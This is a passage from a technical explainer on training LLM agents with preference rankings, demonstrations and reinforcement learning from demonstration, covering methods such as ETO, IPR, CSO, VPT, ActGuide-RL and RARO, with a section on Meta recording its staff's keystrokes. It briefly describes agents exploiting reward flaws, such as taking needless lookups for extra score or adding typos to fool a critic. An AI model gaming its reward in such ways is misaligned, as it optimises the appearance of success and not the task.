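Further rounds of training eventually made the agents worse, starting with the second round in the household tasks. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round used the same expert runs. The method also needed a competent starting point. Applying it to the chat model without any cloning, using pairs of the model's own shopping attempts, reduced the average reward from 17.9 to 12.5.

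They then tried ranking single actions. The agent followed the expert's run up to some step, then chose the next action itself, and they labeled that action good or bad based on the final result. With the same training settings, the shopping score fell from 67.4 to 8.3. A gentler setting brought it back to 62.8, still slightly below cloning. The team suspects that one final result is too unreliable for judging a single action. An agent can choose well and then fail because of a later mistake.

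Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Watch Every Step!* with iterative step-level process refinement (IPR). They scored each action by running five continuations from it and averaging the results. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after finding both charges, and in one of five after opening the wrong account, the two actions score 0.8 and 0.2. IPR creates a pair only when the expert's action scores higher by a set margin and the agent's attempt also ends worse. Each pair contains the two runs from that step onwards. Training combines these pairs with whole-run pairs and continued imitation of the expert.

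On shopping, database queries and household tasks, IPR averaged 69.4, compared with 66.4 for ETO and 60.6 for cloning. Removing the step pairs lowered the shopping score from 71.3 to 66.4, while removing the whole-run pairs lowered it only to 70.2. Removing the imitation term lowered scores the most, to 61.8 for shopping and 31.7 for database queries. DPO optimizes only the gap between two options, so it can widen the gap while making both less probable, which is a serious flaw in tasks with few correct actions and many wrong ones. In the shopping task, IPR's estimates ordered pairs of actions correctly up to 82% of the time, as judged by a separate scoring rule. IPR took three times as long to train as ETO.

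*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, by Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), is more selective. The premise of their method, CSO, is that most steps in a failed run don't matter much and a few decide the result. It begins with the agent's own failures:

1. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions.
2. A process reward model scores the agent's action and the alternatives between 0 and 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores low and an alternative scores high.
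3. The agent takes that alternative and continues by itself to the end.
4. If it now succeeds, the alternative and the original action become a pair for DPO.

In the faulty refund run, the candidate would be the fourth step. It would be paired with an alternative step, refunding a duplicate charge, and the pair would enter the training data only if the agent then completed the task correctly. The earlier lookups stay out of the data, so training doesn't penalise them.

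Li and colleagues compared several methods on an agent with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need tools, and 100 web-search tasks from XBench. The table gives the percentage solved on GAIA and the score on XBench. Step-DPO ranks actions by the process reward model's scores alone.

| Method | Preferred and rejected items | GAIA | XBench |
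|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None | 35.9 | 23 |
| ETO | Expert's successful run, agent's failed run | 38.9 | 22 |
| Step-DPO | Higher-scored and lower-scored actions | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR | Steps from a successful run, matching steps from a failed one | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | Verified alternative, agent's original action | 49.5 | 29 |

CSO correctly answered about 14 more GAIA questions than the starting agent. It answered about five more than IPR, which is too few to settle which method is better. Comparisons between versions of CSO are more informative. Adding the final check cut the number of pairs from 4,126 to 671, covering about 16% of steps, and raised the score from 43.6 to 49.5. When both the good and the bad actions came from the agent, the score fell to 42.7. Some of the benefit therefore came from the stronger model's actions, which are in effect one-step demonstrations.

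In this check, a successful continuation doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random may succeed on a second attempt from almost any point. Running several continuations from both actions, as IPR does, would give better evidence but take more compute.

All these step methods also require returning the agent to an earlier situation. Truong and colleagues propose instead matching similar situations from two separate runs and ranking the actions taken there. This avoids the reset, but the action from the better run is always ranked higher, so a sensible lookup in a failed run can be ranked as the worse action.

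### Who or what supplies the ranking

The rankings in the later experiments rarely come from people, though the word "preference" can suggest that they do. ETO ranks runs by the environment's final score. IPR derives its step pairs from averages of that score, and CSO checks its alternatives against known answers. Li and colleagues state that their pipeline needs no human labour to build the pairs. Jelley and colleagues used a rule, and Lang and colleagues used a language model or sale prices. Among the agent experiments here, only those using Christiano and colleagues' clips and DeepMind's marks of progress took their training signal from human judgements.

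The results therefore show that pairs of runs or actions can improve an agent when the verdicts are mostly right, but not that people could supply such verdicts for a software task with 64 turns. They also weaken the objection that DPO is unsuited to long tasks, since the same loss gave very different results depending on how the developers chose the pairs. A developer with a reliable test of success can turn the test's results into rankings or use them directly as rewards. Song and colleagues chose rankings because they found direct reinforcement learning unstable. In their household tasks, PPO reduced the cloned agent's score on unfamiliar cases from 67.2 to 29.1.

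### What people compare when they rank behaviour

Human rankings may also contain information that a success test lacks. The formula of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people look at the quality of the decisions. Their measure is regret, the amount by which the agent's choices fall short of the best ones available. In their formula, the sums of reward give way to sums of the optimal advantage A*:

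P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ A* in clip 1 − Σ A* in clip 2 )

The advantage of an action is the best expected result after taking it minus the best expected result before taking it. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Regret is the negative of the advantage.

Judges might compare two clips of the fourth step of the refund task. In one, the agent refunds a duplicate charge. In the other, it refunds a different order and can't reverse the payment. The outcome reward arrives only at the end of the run, so both clips contain a reward of 0, and the reward formula predicts an even split among judges. The regret formula uses the advantage of each step, which is 0 for the correct refund and −1 for the wrong one, because the wrong refund lowers the best possible result from 1 to 0. It predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the correct refund.

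Knox and colleagues found that regret explained people's choices better than collected reward did, though they left tests with deep learning to later work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example with two clips that both collect a reward of −2. One has a regret of 4, and the regret formula predicts that people will prefer the other.

If people do rank by regret, a reward model trained with the older formula learns something close to the advantage, which its developers then treat as reward. With exact values this would do little harm, because the best policy would still get the highest total. But comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point of the scores. Adding 0.1 to the score of every step changes none of the predicted preferences, but an agent that can choose when to stop then gains another 0.1 for each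 needless lookup. Christiano and colleagues had removed episodes of variable length from their experiments for a different reason, so their agents couldn't choose when to stop.

It would help trajectory DPO if people ranked by regret. At the best policy, each term β log(π/π₀) in the loss equals the advantage of that action, with the penalty included. The loss therefore already compares trajectories by the quantity that Knox and colleagues think people judge, and luck doesn't affect the comparison.

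Suppose an account shows four charges, two of them duplicates. One agent checks the records and refunds a duplicate. Another picks a charge at random and happens to refund a duplicate. Both runs earn a reward of 1, but the guess had only a 50% chance of success, so its advantage was −0.5. A judge who watches both runs can prefer the careful one, and the regret formula gives that preference a probability of 62%. ETO would discard the pair because both runs passed the test.

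## The case for training on demonstrated procedures

The experiment with jump pads in a video game showed that ranking does little for behaviour that an agent almost never produces. Supporters of demonstration conclude that someone has to show the agent the procedure. He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, argue that reinforcement learning works only as well as the underlying model allows. They thought that collecting records of computer use remained crucial because the models of early 2025 were still poor at using computers.

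### Copying one action at a time

The loss for behaviour cloning has one term for each action in the recording. For a five-step refund, it is:

L = −[ log π(a₀|s₀) + log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + log π(a₃|s₃) + log π(a₄|s₄) ]

Here each s is a situation in the recording and each a is the clerk's action in it. An action adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy already takes it with probability 0.9, but 6.9 if that probability is 0.001, so training concentrates on the steps the policy would have got wrong.

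Suppose the payment system accepts a refund only after someone has opened a dispute record, and the agent does this in one attempt in 1,000. A judge who compares pairs of the agent's attempts will see the action in about one pair in 500. If the task needs two such actions and they are independent, only about one attempt in a million will contain both. A single recording of a clerk doing the task contains both, and cloning trains the agent on each separately. Developers can put expert runs into the ranked pairs, as ETO did, but the new action still comes from a demonstration.

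### How much information each signal carries

The difference can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, so a verdict on which of two runs is better carries at most 1 bit. If the agent has 30 possible actions at each of the five steps, there are 30⁵, or about 24.3 million, possible sequences. A demonstration picks out one of them:

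5 × log₂ 30 ≈ 24.5 bits

Finding the same sequence through rankings would take at least 25 verdicts, even if each one eliminated half of the remaining possibilities.

Most verdicts carry less than 1 bit because judges are unreliable. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If two judges are equally reliable and err independently, 73% agreement means each is right about 84% of the time, and each verdict carries only about 0.36 bits. But a labeller who ranks nine outputs can supply up to 18.5 bits at once.

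The figure of 24.5 bits is also a maximum. It applies to a policy that gives all 30 actions equal probability, whereas a pretrained model can already predict that a clerk handling a payment complaint will start by opening the account. An action the model gives probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If the model gives 0.9 to four of the clerk's actions and 0.1 to the correct refund, the demonstration carries 4 × 0.15 + 3.32, or about 3.9 bits. Most of that information concerns the refund, the action the model was least likely to get right.

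Even then, a count of bits doesn't measure usefulness. Some of the 3.9 bits may reflect an arbitrary habit, such as searching by the customer's name when the order number would work as well. A verdict always concerns quality, and it can train the agent to avoid an action, which a recording of a correct run can't do. This may be why ETO gained more from comparing successes with failures than from additional successes.

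The human time required also varies. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips, so one person could make about 200 comparisons in 15 minutes. Ranking loses much of this speed advantage when the judge has to read and check a long piece of work.

### Demonstrated browsing and ranked answers in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, an early OpenAI project, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected both demonstrations and preferences for the same task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. They built a text-only browser with a short list of commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. At each step, the model received a written summary of the current page and its past actions, then issued one command. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer supported by the passages it had quoted.

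GPT-3 couldn't use this browser at first because it couldn't write commands in a valid format. So contractors answered about 6,000 questions with a graphical version of the browser, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict their commands. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models. They judged the answers and the quoted references, without rating the searches and clicks that produced them. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,500 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing.

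The demonstrations gave the model a working procedure, and the rankings then improved the results. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons, had the cloned model with 175 billion parameters answer each question 64 times, and kept the attempt that the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the cloned model's ordinary ones 68% of the time. When the team instead used reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred the resulting answers 58% of the time. Part of the first method's lead came from the extra computation used to make 64 attempts at every question.

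People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' answers in 56% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the rankings were essential, since a model that only imitates people would not normally be expected to beat them. They acknowledge that such a model might do so if it made fewer random errors than the people it imitates.

Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the policy's score from a separate reward model by only about 0.13, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%. If that trend continued, matching the benefit of choosing among 64 answers would have taken more than 50 times as many demonstrations. The project therefore supports cloning as a starting point for training an agent more than it supports cloning alone.

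### Recovering actions from video

Demonstrations cost a lot to collect, but the web already holds a huge number of videos of people using software. Cloning can't use them directly, because a video shows the screen without recording which keys the person pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to fill in the missing actions, and tested it on the building game Minecraft:

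1. Contractors played the game while software recorded the screen, their keypresses and their mouse movements. The largest set of these recordings used for training lasted 1,962 hours.
2. The team trained an inverse dynamics model on the recordings. This is a model that infers which action someone took from what the screen showed before and after it.
3. The inverse dynamics model labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web with its best guesses.
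4. The team trained a policy by behaviour cloning on the labelled videos.

The inverse dynamics model and the policy predict the same action, aₜ, from different information:

inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Each o is a frame of video and T is the last one. The inverse dynamics model sees later frames as well as earlier ones, so if the inventory window opens in the next frame, it can infer that the player must have pressed the key that opens it. The policy sees only the past, so it has to predict whether the player is about to open the inventory. Inferring the key is much easier, and the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to predict actions equally well. It identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as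 useful as the full set. Collecting 70,000 hours of recordings with the real actions would have cost millions.

The cloned policy learned to cut down trees, turn the logs into planks and sometimes build a crafting table, a sequence that takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. It made 0.19 tables an hour, while contractors made 5.44. Further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses taught it to make wooden and stone tools, which it had not done before.

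Baker and colleagues found the clearest evidence for the claim about untried steps when they added reinforcement learning. The agent had to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes and received a reward for each item it obtained along the way. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which a policy that attacked at random half the time would manage in about one in a billion billion tries.

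A policy that started with random parameters earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the cloned model learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the iron, probably because it almost never tried to. The team then trained the cloned model to imitate videos of the early part of the game before starting reinforcement learning. This version made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people given the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

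The experiment shows that copying demonstrations can make a task learnable when trial and error alone fails. But it overstates how hard trial and error would be for a language-model agent, because the policy that failed started with no prior knowledge. A model trained on software manuals will rarely begin by pressing keys at random.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, applied the same idea to ordinary software. Their inverse dynamics model takes two consecutive screenshots and infers the action between them: a click, the release of the mouse button, a scroll, typing, a pause or a mouse movement. It also infers where the person clicked or what they typed. The team trained it on about 600,000 transitions that a program recorded while browsing the web, so this stage needed no human annotators. They then used it to turn 53,125 tutorial videos about 69 applications into trajectories.

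On held-out web pages, the inverse dynamics model got the complete action right 91.7% of the time. TongUI, an existing method that prompts a computer-use model to label the videos, got 72.3% right. If errors are independent, the chance that a ten-step trajectory contains no wrong labels is about 42% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower one.

The team trained two open 7-billion-parameter models on the same videos with each set of labels. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed on OSWorld, which uses Linux, and on WindowsAgentArena.

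| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Trained on TongUI labels | Trained on *Watch and Learn* labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL | OSWorld | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | OSWorld | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |

Qwen, which had no specialised training in computer use, gained the most. UI-TARS already had such training and improved only with the better labels. TongUI's labels came from UI-TARS, so in the lower two rows the model was trained partly on its own errors in labelling what people had done.

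### What 312 human recordings contributed

He and colleagues took the opposite approach and began with very few recordings. Two people spent a day doing tasks on their own Windows computers, at about three minutes per task, while a program recorded their screens and actions. This produced 312 usable trajectories. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote a plausible line of reasoning for each human action and, at each step, proposed nine alternative next actions with reasons of its own. Nobody carried out the alternatives to see whether they worked. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on about 27,000 examples to predict both the human actions and the alternatives, and called the result PC Agent-E.

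Training raised PC Agent-E's success rate on 141 Windows tasks from 14.9% to 36.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had helped to train it, scored 32.6%, or 35.4% with extended reasoning. With so few tasks, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the two models performed about equally well.

Little of the improvement came from the people's actions. When He and colleagues trained on only the human actions, with the reasoning that Claude had written, the success rate rose by just 15% in relative terms, to about 17%. This was three additional tasks, compared with 30 for the full method.

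The recordings may have contributed more than these figures show. A person had to get far enough into each task to reach the situations where Claude made suggestions, and a weaker agent might have got stuck much earlier. To measure this, the team would have needed to train a version on Claude's own attempts at whole tasks. The result is good evidence that demonstrations can teach an agent to use a computer, though only weak evidence that the demonstrations have to come from people.

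It also weakens the reason WebGPT needed demonstrations. The Qwen model could issue valid commands from written instructions before any of this training, whereas GPT-3 had to learn the command format from human demonstrations.

### The supply of recorded work in 2026

Employers can record far more work than two volunteers can. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US staff's computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to memos seen by Reuters and described in Geo.tv's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software covers a list of work-related apps and websites. In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a spokesperson defended the plan with the basic argument for demonstration, saying that Meta's models need "real examples of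 how people actually use" computers, such as mouse movements, clicking buttons and finding items in dropdown menus.

The volunteers recorded by He and colleagues did a defined task and threw away unsatisfactory attempts. Meta's recordings of ordinary working days would not be divided into tasks, so someone would have to work out where each task begins, what its goal was and whether it succeeded. It is also unclear how much Meta's programme has contributed to any agent. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found contradictory accounts of whether Meta had trained a model on the data.

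Other companies pay people to teach models their jobs. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The total doesn't separate demonstrations from other kinds of training data. Recording simple computer tasks costs far less. One collection of 22,000 recorded tasks took six months and cost about $32,000, or $1.45 per task. *Watch and Learn* warned that collecting millions would cost well over half a million dollars, but Mercor's contractors earn about eight times that amount in a day. Large developers are probably limited less by money than by the time of people who can demonstrate difficult professional work.

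A demonstration can also be useful without training. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature that lets subscribers teach Claude a task by recording their screen and describing what they are doing. Claude reviews the recording, which can last about ten minutes, and proposes a "skill", a set of written instructions that it can load when a similar task comes up. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains that users can read the proposal before saving it and edit it afterwards.

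The recording gives one user's agent a procedure to read without changing the model's parameters, so this isn't behaviour cloning. The agent still needs to be capable enough to follow the procedure. For a shop with an unusual refund process, a recording may be enough.

### Who agrees to the recording

When a Meta employee asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied that there was no such option on a work laptop, according to Token Runner. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth had described the company's aim as a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Meta was therefore telling staff to help train systems that might take over much of their work, in the same month that it announced plans to cut about a tenth of its workforce.

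More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Meta then allowed staff to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Meta paused the programme on 22 June after sensitive data from it became visible to the whole company, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026).

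Paying volunteers solves part of the problem. Mercor's contractors choose to take part, but others in their professions have no say and may also lose work. A recording can also expose people who haven't agreed to it, such as a customer whose name and payment details are on the screen when a clerk agrees to record a refund. Anthropic warns users to close private conversations and not to type passwords while recording, and says it keeps screenshots from the session but not the video or audio.

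These are objections to particular ways of collecting demonstrations. In one day, two people collected all the demonstrations that He and colleagues needed, and a developer can record them with invented customers in a test copy of the payment system. Invented cases are less useful when the odd details of real work matter, and Meta recorded its own staff to capture those details.

### Reasons that a recording leaves out

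A screen recording of the refund may show the clerk looking at two charges and clicking on the second, but it doesn't show that the clerk compared the order numbers first. A policy trained on many such recordings could learn to refund the second charge, which would work until an account's charges appeared in a different order.

The Minecraft policy had a related weakness. It learned to predict players' next actions but not their goals, so users could not direct it to do a particular task. Training it with the videos' captions as well made it slightly responsive to instructions.

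Developers can ask a model to supply the missing reasons, as He and colleagues did. *Watch and Learn* tested what such explanations add when an agent reads demonstrations in its prompt instead of training on them. OpenAI's o3 completed 21.8% of OSWorld tasks both with no examples and with only frames from relevant videos. Adding the inferred actions raised this to 23.0%, and adding reasons written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 24.3%. Gemini itself and Claude 4 Sonnet also did better with the reasons than with the actions alone, though each gain across the three models was only one or two points.

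A reason written afterwards may still be wrong. Claude could say that the clerk clicked the second charge because it was more recent, and cloning would then teach the agent a false rule along with a correct action. Asking the person is safer. Anthropic recommends that users talk while they record, because their narration can explain why they skip a step or how they choose between two options.

### Copied mistakes

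The loss for behaviour cloning does not measure the quality of a demonstration, so training raises the probability of a mistaken click just as it does for a correct one. This is a problem whether or not an agent's own small errors accumulate over a long task. The TongUI labels show that bad examples can make an agent worse. UI-TARS completed 18.1% of the Windows tasks before training on those labels and 12.9% afterwards.

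Filtering demonstrations removes some mistakes. Annotators working for He and colleagues could discard poor attempts or rewrite a task's description to match what they had actually done, and the researchers then used a set of rules to delete faulty steps. Baker and colleagues filtered their videos for clear pictures and the right version of the game, but not for skilled play, so their policy learned from both good and bad players.

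Selecting only completed tasks can introduce its own bias. OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, which an agent passes by declaring that it can't do them. After Qwen trained on the 312 recordings and their added actions, its score on the impossible tasks fell from 86.7% to 63.3%, while its score on the feasible ones rose from 4.4% to 10.9%. He and colleagues point out that a weak model can score well on impossible tasks by giving up often. But all the recordings showed tasks that people had finished, so they also gave the model little chance to learn when giving up is correct.

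A check on the final result will also miss some bad habits. A clerk in a hurry might refund a charge before confirming that it was a duplicate. If it was, the account ends up correct and the recording passes the check. An agent that copies the clerk will refund charges before verifying them.

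## How reinforcement learning from demonstration works

In reinforcement learning from demonstration, the agent attempts tasks itself as well as copying recorded demonstrations. Developers can use the recordings to guide what the agent tries, supply its reward, correct its mistakes or give it examples to compare. These four uses differ in what else the developer needs.

| Use of the demonstrations | Expert on call during training | Environment to practise in | Test of success |
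|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding exploration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplying the reward | No | Yes | No |
| Correcting the agent's own runs | Yes | Yes | Only in some versions |
| Providing actions to compare | No | Only for later practice | Only for later practice |

### Keeping demonstrations in the training data

The simplest way to combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning is to train the agent to imitate the demonstrations first, then improve it through reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to predict 30 million expert moves, then improved by playing against itself. This approach uses demonstrations only as a starting point, whereas *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) uses them throughout training.

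The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action, the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. Training moves each value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.

Recordings alone are a poor basis for this. They show what follows from the expert's actions but not from any others, so the agent's values for the other actions are guesses. Taking the best action in the next situation often means taking the most overestimated guess, which training then spreads to earlier steps. Hester and colleagues added a loss that keeps the other actions below the expert's:

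J = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and the margin m(a) is zero for that action and positive for every other action. Suppose the margin is 0.5, and the agent values the correct refund at 0.6 and a wrong one at 0.9. The loss is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.6, or 0.8. It reaches zero only when the agent values the correct refund at least 0.5 higher than any wrong one.

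The agent first trains on recorded demonstrations, then starts to play. It adds its own steps to a memory of limited size that also holds the demonstrations. When the memory is full, new steps replace the agent's oldest ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently. Training samples a step more often if the agent predicted its value badly, so the balance between demonstrations and new experience adjusts automatically.

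This agent outscored a similar algorithm without demonstrations over the first million steps on 41 of 42 Atari games. The other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent with demonstrations also beat pure imitation on 39 games and the best human demonstration on 14. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* used the same algorithm but replaced the game's score with a reward model fitted to human rankings.

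### Giving hints where the agent fails alone

Language-model agents can also get stuck when they never reach a reward. In GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every score equals the group's average. Suppose again that the payment system requires a dispute record, and that the agent opens one in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. With eight attempts per group, more than 99% of groups contain no success.

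Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, use recorded actions as hints for such tasks. Their method, ActGuide-RL, needs only the actions, such as search queries and page visits, without the expert's reasoning:

1. The agent makes eight attempts without help.
2. If at least one succeeds, training continues as usual.
3. If all eight fail, the system adds the first k recorded actions to the prompt as a suggested plan. It searches for the smallest k that lets the agent succeed.
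4. Training combines hinted and unhinted attempts to improve the policy that acts without hints.

Suppose a clerk's recording has six actions, and the fourth opens the dispute record. The system tries a hint of three actions, which fails, then five, which works, then four, which also works. It uses the four-action hint, and the agent completes the refund and the message by itself.

The last step needs a correction, because the agent must eventually work without the hint. Training multiplies the credit for each token by a ratio, within set limits:

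ratio = π(token without the hint) / π_old(token with the hint)

π_old is the policy that made the attempt. If the agent wrote a token with probability 0.8 after reading the hint but would write it with probability 0.2 without one, the token gets a quarter of the usual weight. Longer hints push the two probabilities further apart and make the updates noisier, which is why the method looks for the shortest hint that works.

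Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching the web. They compared ActGuide-RL with ordinary reinforcement learning and with cloning on 4,000 complete trajectories that included an expert's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four benchmarks.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
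|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| ActGuide-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 |
| Cloning, then ActGuide-RL | 40.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

The gain on WebWalkerQA is the most convincing because that test has 680 questions, far more than GAIA or XBench. Cloning remained better on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult Chinese search questions, but did worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On GPQA, the model trained with cloning and reinforcement learning scored 29.9%, compared with 36.9% for ActGuide-RL without cloning.

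Using hints sparingly improved the agent's WebWalkerQA score. The score fell to 23.8% when the team also gave hints on tasks the agent had not failed, and to 35.0% when the team stopped looking for the shortest sufficient hint.

Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to use the huge number of actions people take on computers every day, but their hints came from successful runs by a larger search model, Tongyi-DeepResearch. The method also needs a test of success to determine when the agent needs a hint and when a hint has worked. For this, they used a language model to compare the agent's answers with known correct ones.

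### Inferring a reward from the expert's behaviour

A shop may have no program that can test for good customer service, but it can still record good clerks. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the clerks' behaviour. Infinitely many rewards would do so, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, including the clerks'.

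Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. They describe each run by a list of features, such as how many records the clerk opened and whether the refund was correct. Many probability distributions over runs would match the expert's average features. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random one that still matches. It has the form:

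P(τ) = e^(R(τ)) / Z, where R(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …

Each f is a feature of the run τ, each w is a weight the method learns, and Z is the sum of e^(R) over all possible runs. A run whose reward is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. If actions can have more than one result, each run is also weighted by the probability of the environment's responses, as in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

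Training chooses the weights that make the recorded runs most probable. The direction of each update is simple, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out:

change in w ∝ expert's average features − average features predicted with the current w

Suppose only two runs are possible, one with the correct refund and one with a wrong refund, and the single feature is 1 for the correct refund. The clerk is right in 95% of recordings. With w at 0, the formula gives the correct refund a probability of 50%, and the gap of 0.45 pushes w up. w stops rising at about 2.9, where the predicted probability is also 95%. The method can handle the clerk's occasional mistakes because the formula gives them a lower probability. Ziebart and colleagues wanted this property because their data on drivers' routes was noisy and imperfect.

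When only two runs are possible, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. A demonstration counts as choosing one run over all other possible runs, while a ranking chooses between two. Realistic tasks have too many possible runs to compute Z, so methods for these tasks estimate the predicted features from the agent's own practice runs. They therefore usually need an environment for the agent to practice in.

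### Rewarding behaviour that resembles the expert's

Adversarial imitation replaces the list of features with a discriminator, a model that estimates how likely it is that a run came from the expert. Developers train it on runs by the expert and the agent. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator rates its runs as more likely to be the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator learns to detect subtler differences, and the agent then learns to remove those too. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016.

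*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied this idea to language models that reason before answering. The data contained questions and expert answers but not the experts' reasoning. The same model was used as the policy, which wrote answers, and as the critic, which judged them. At first, the critic received one answer at a time and classified it as written by an expert or by the policy. This became unstable as the policy improved, because a critic that can't distinguish the two classifies answers at random, which makes the policy's reward random too.

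The final method, RARO, shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic picks the better answer or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking the expert's answer, the policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer, and each earns a partial reward for a tie. The training signal is therefore a ranking that a model produces from demonstrations, without human judges.

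Cai and colleagues tested RARO on poetry, which has no automatic checker. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on expert poems and had GPT-5 compare the model's poems with the experts'. RARO's win rate was 19.1 percentage points above that of the best alternative method. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, RARO came close to reinforcement learning with an automatic checker and beat the best other method without one by 13.7 points.

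The puzzle results are stronger evidence because people may not prefer the same poems as GPT-5. Both tasks require only a single answer, so the experiment doesn't test RARO on a series of actions.

The critic may also rely on superficial clues. If the clerks' messages contain typos and the agent's don't, the agent can earn more reward by adding typos. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to prevent this by adding the model's own solutions to the critic's examples, labeled good if their final answer matches the expert's and bad if it doesn't. The bad examples also include expert solutions with errors added. This works for questions with a definite answer, but not for tasks like writing poetry, where there is no final answer to compare.

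### Correcting the agent's own runs

An expert who is available during training can help with the mistakes the agent actually makes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell built their algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, around this idea:

1. Train a policy by cloning the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
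4. Add the expert's answers to the training data, and train the policy on all the data so far.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the cloned agent refunds a charge for the wrong order, which never happens in the clerk's recordings. In DAgger, the clerk sees this situation and says to reverse the refund, and the agent trains on that answer. This reduces the distribution shift between the recordings and the agent's own runs. DAgger needs no test of success, but the expert has to say what to do in new situations every round. Hester and colleagues point out that DAgger can't teach the agent to do better than the expert, because it never uses a reward from the task.

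On-policy distillation, which Reflection used to build Beam, applies the same principle with a teacher model. The teacher gives a probability for each token the student wrote, and a common version of the method minimises the average of:

log( π_student(token) / π_teacher(token) )

If the student chose the wrong order number with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have chosen it with probability 0.01, that token contributes log 50, or about 3.9. Tokens to which both models give similar probabilities contribute about zero. The student therefore gets feedback on every token.

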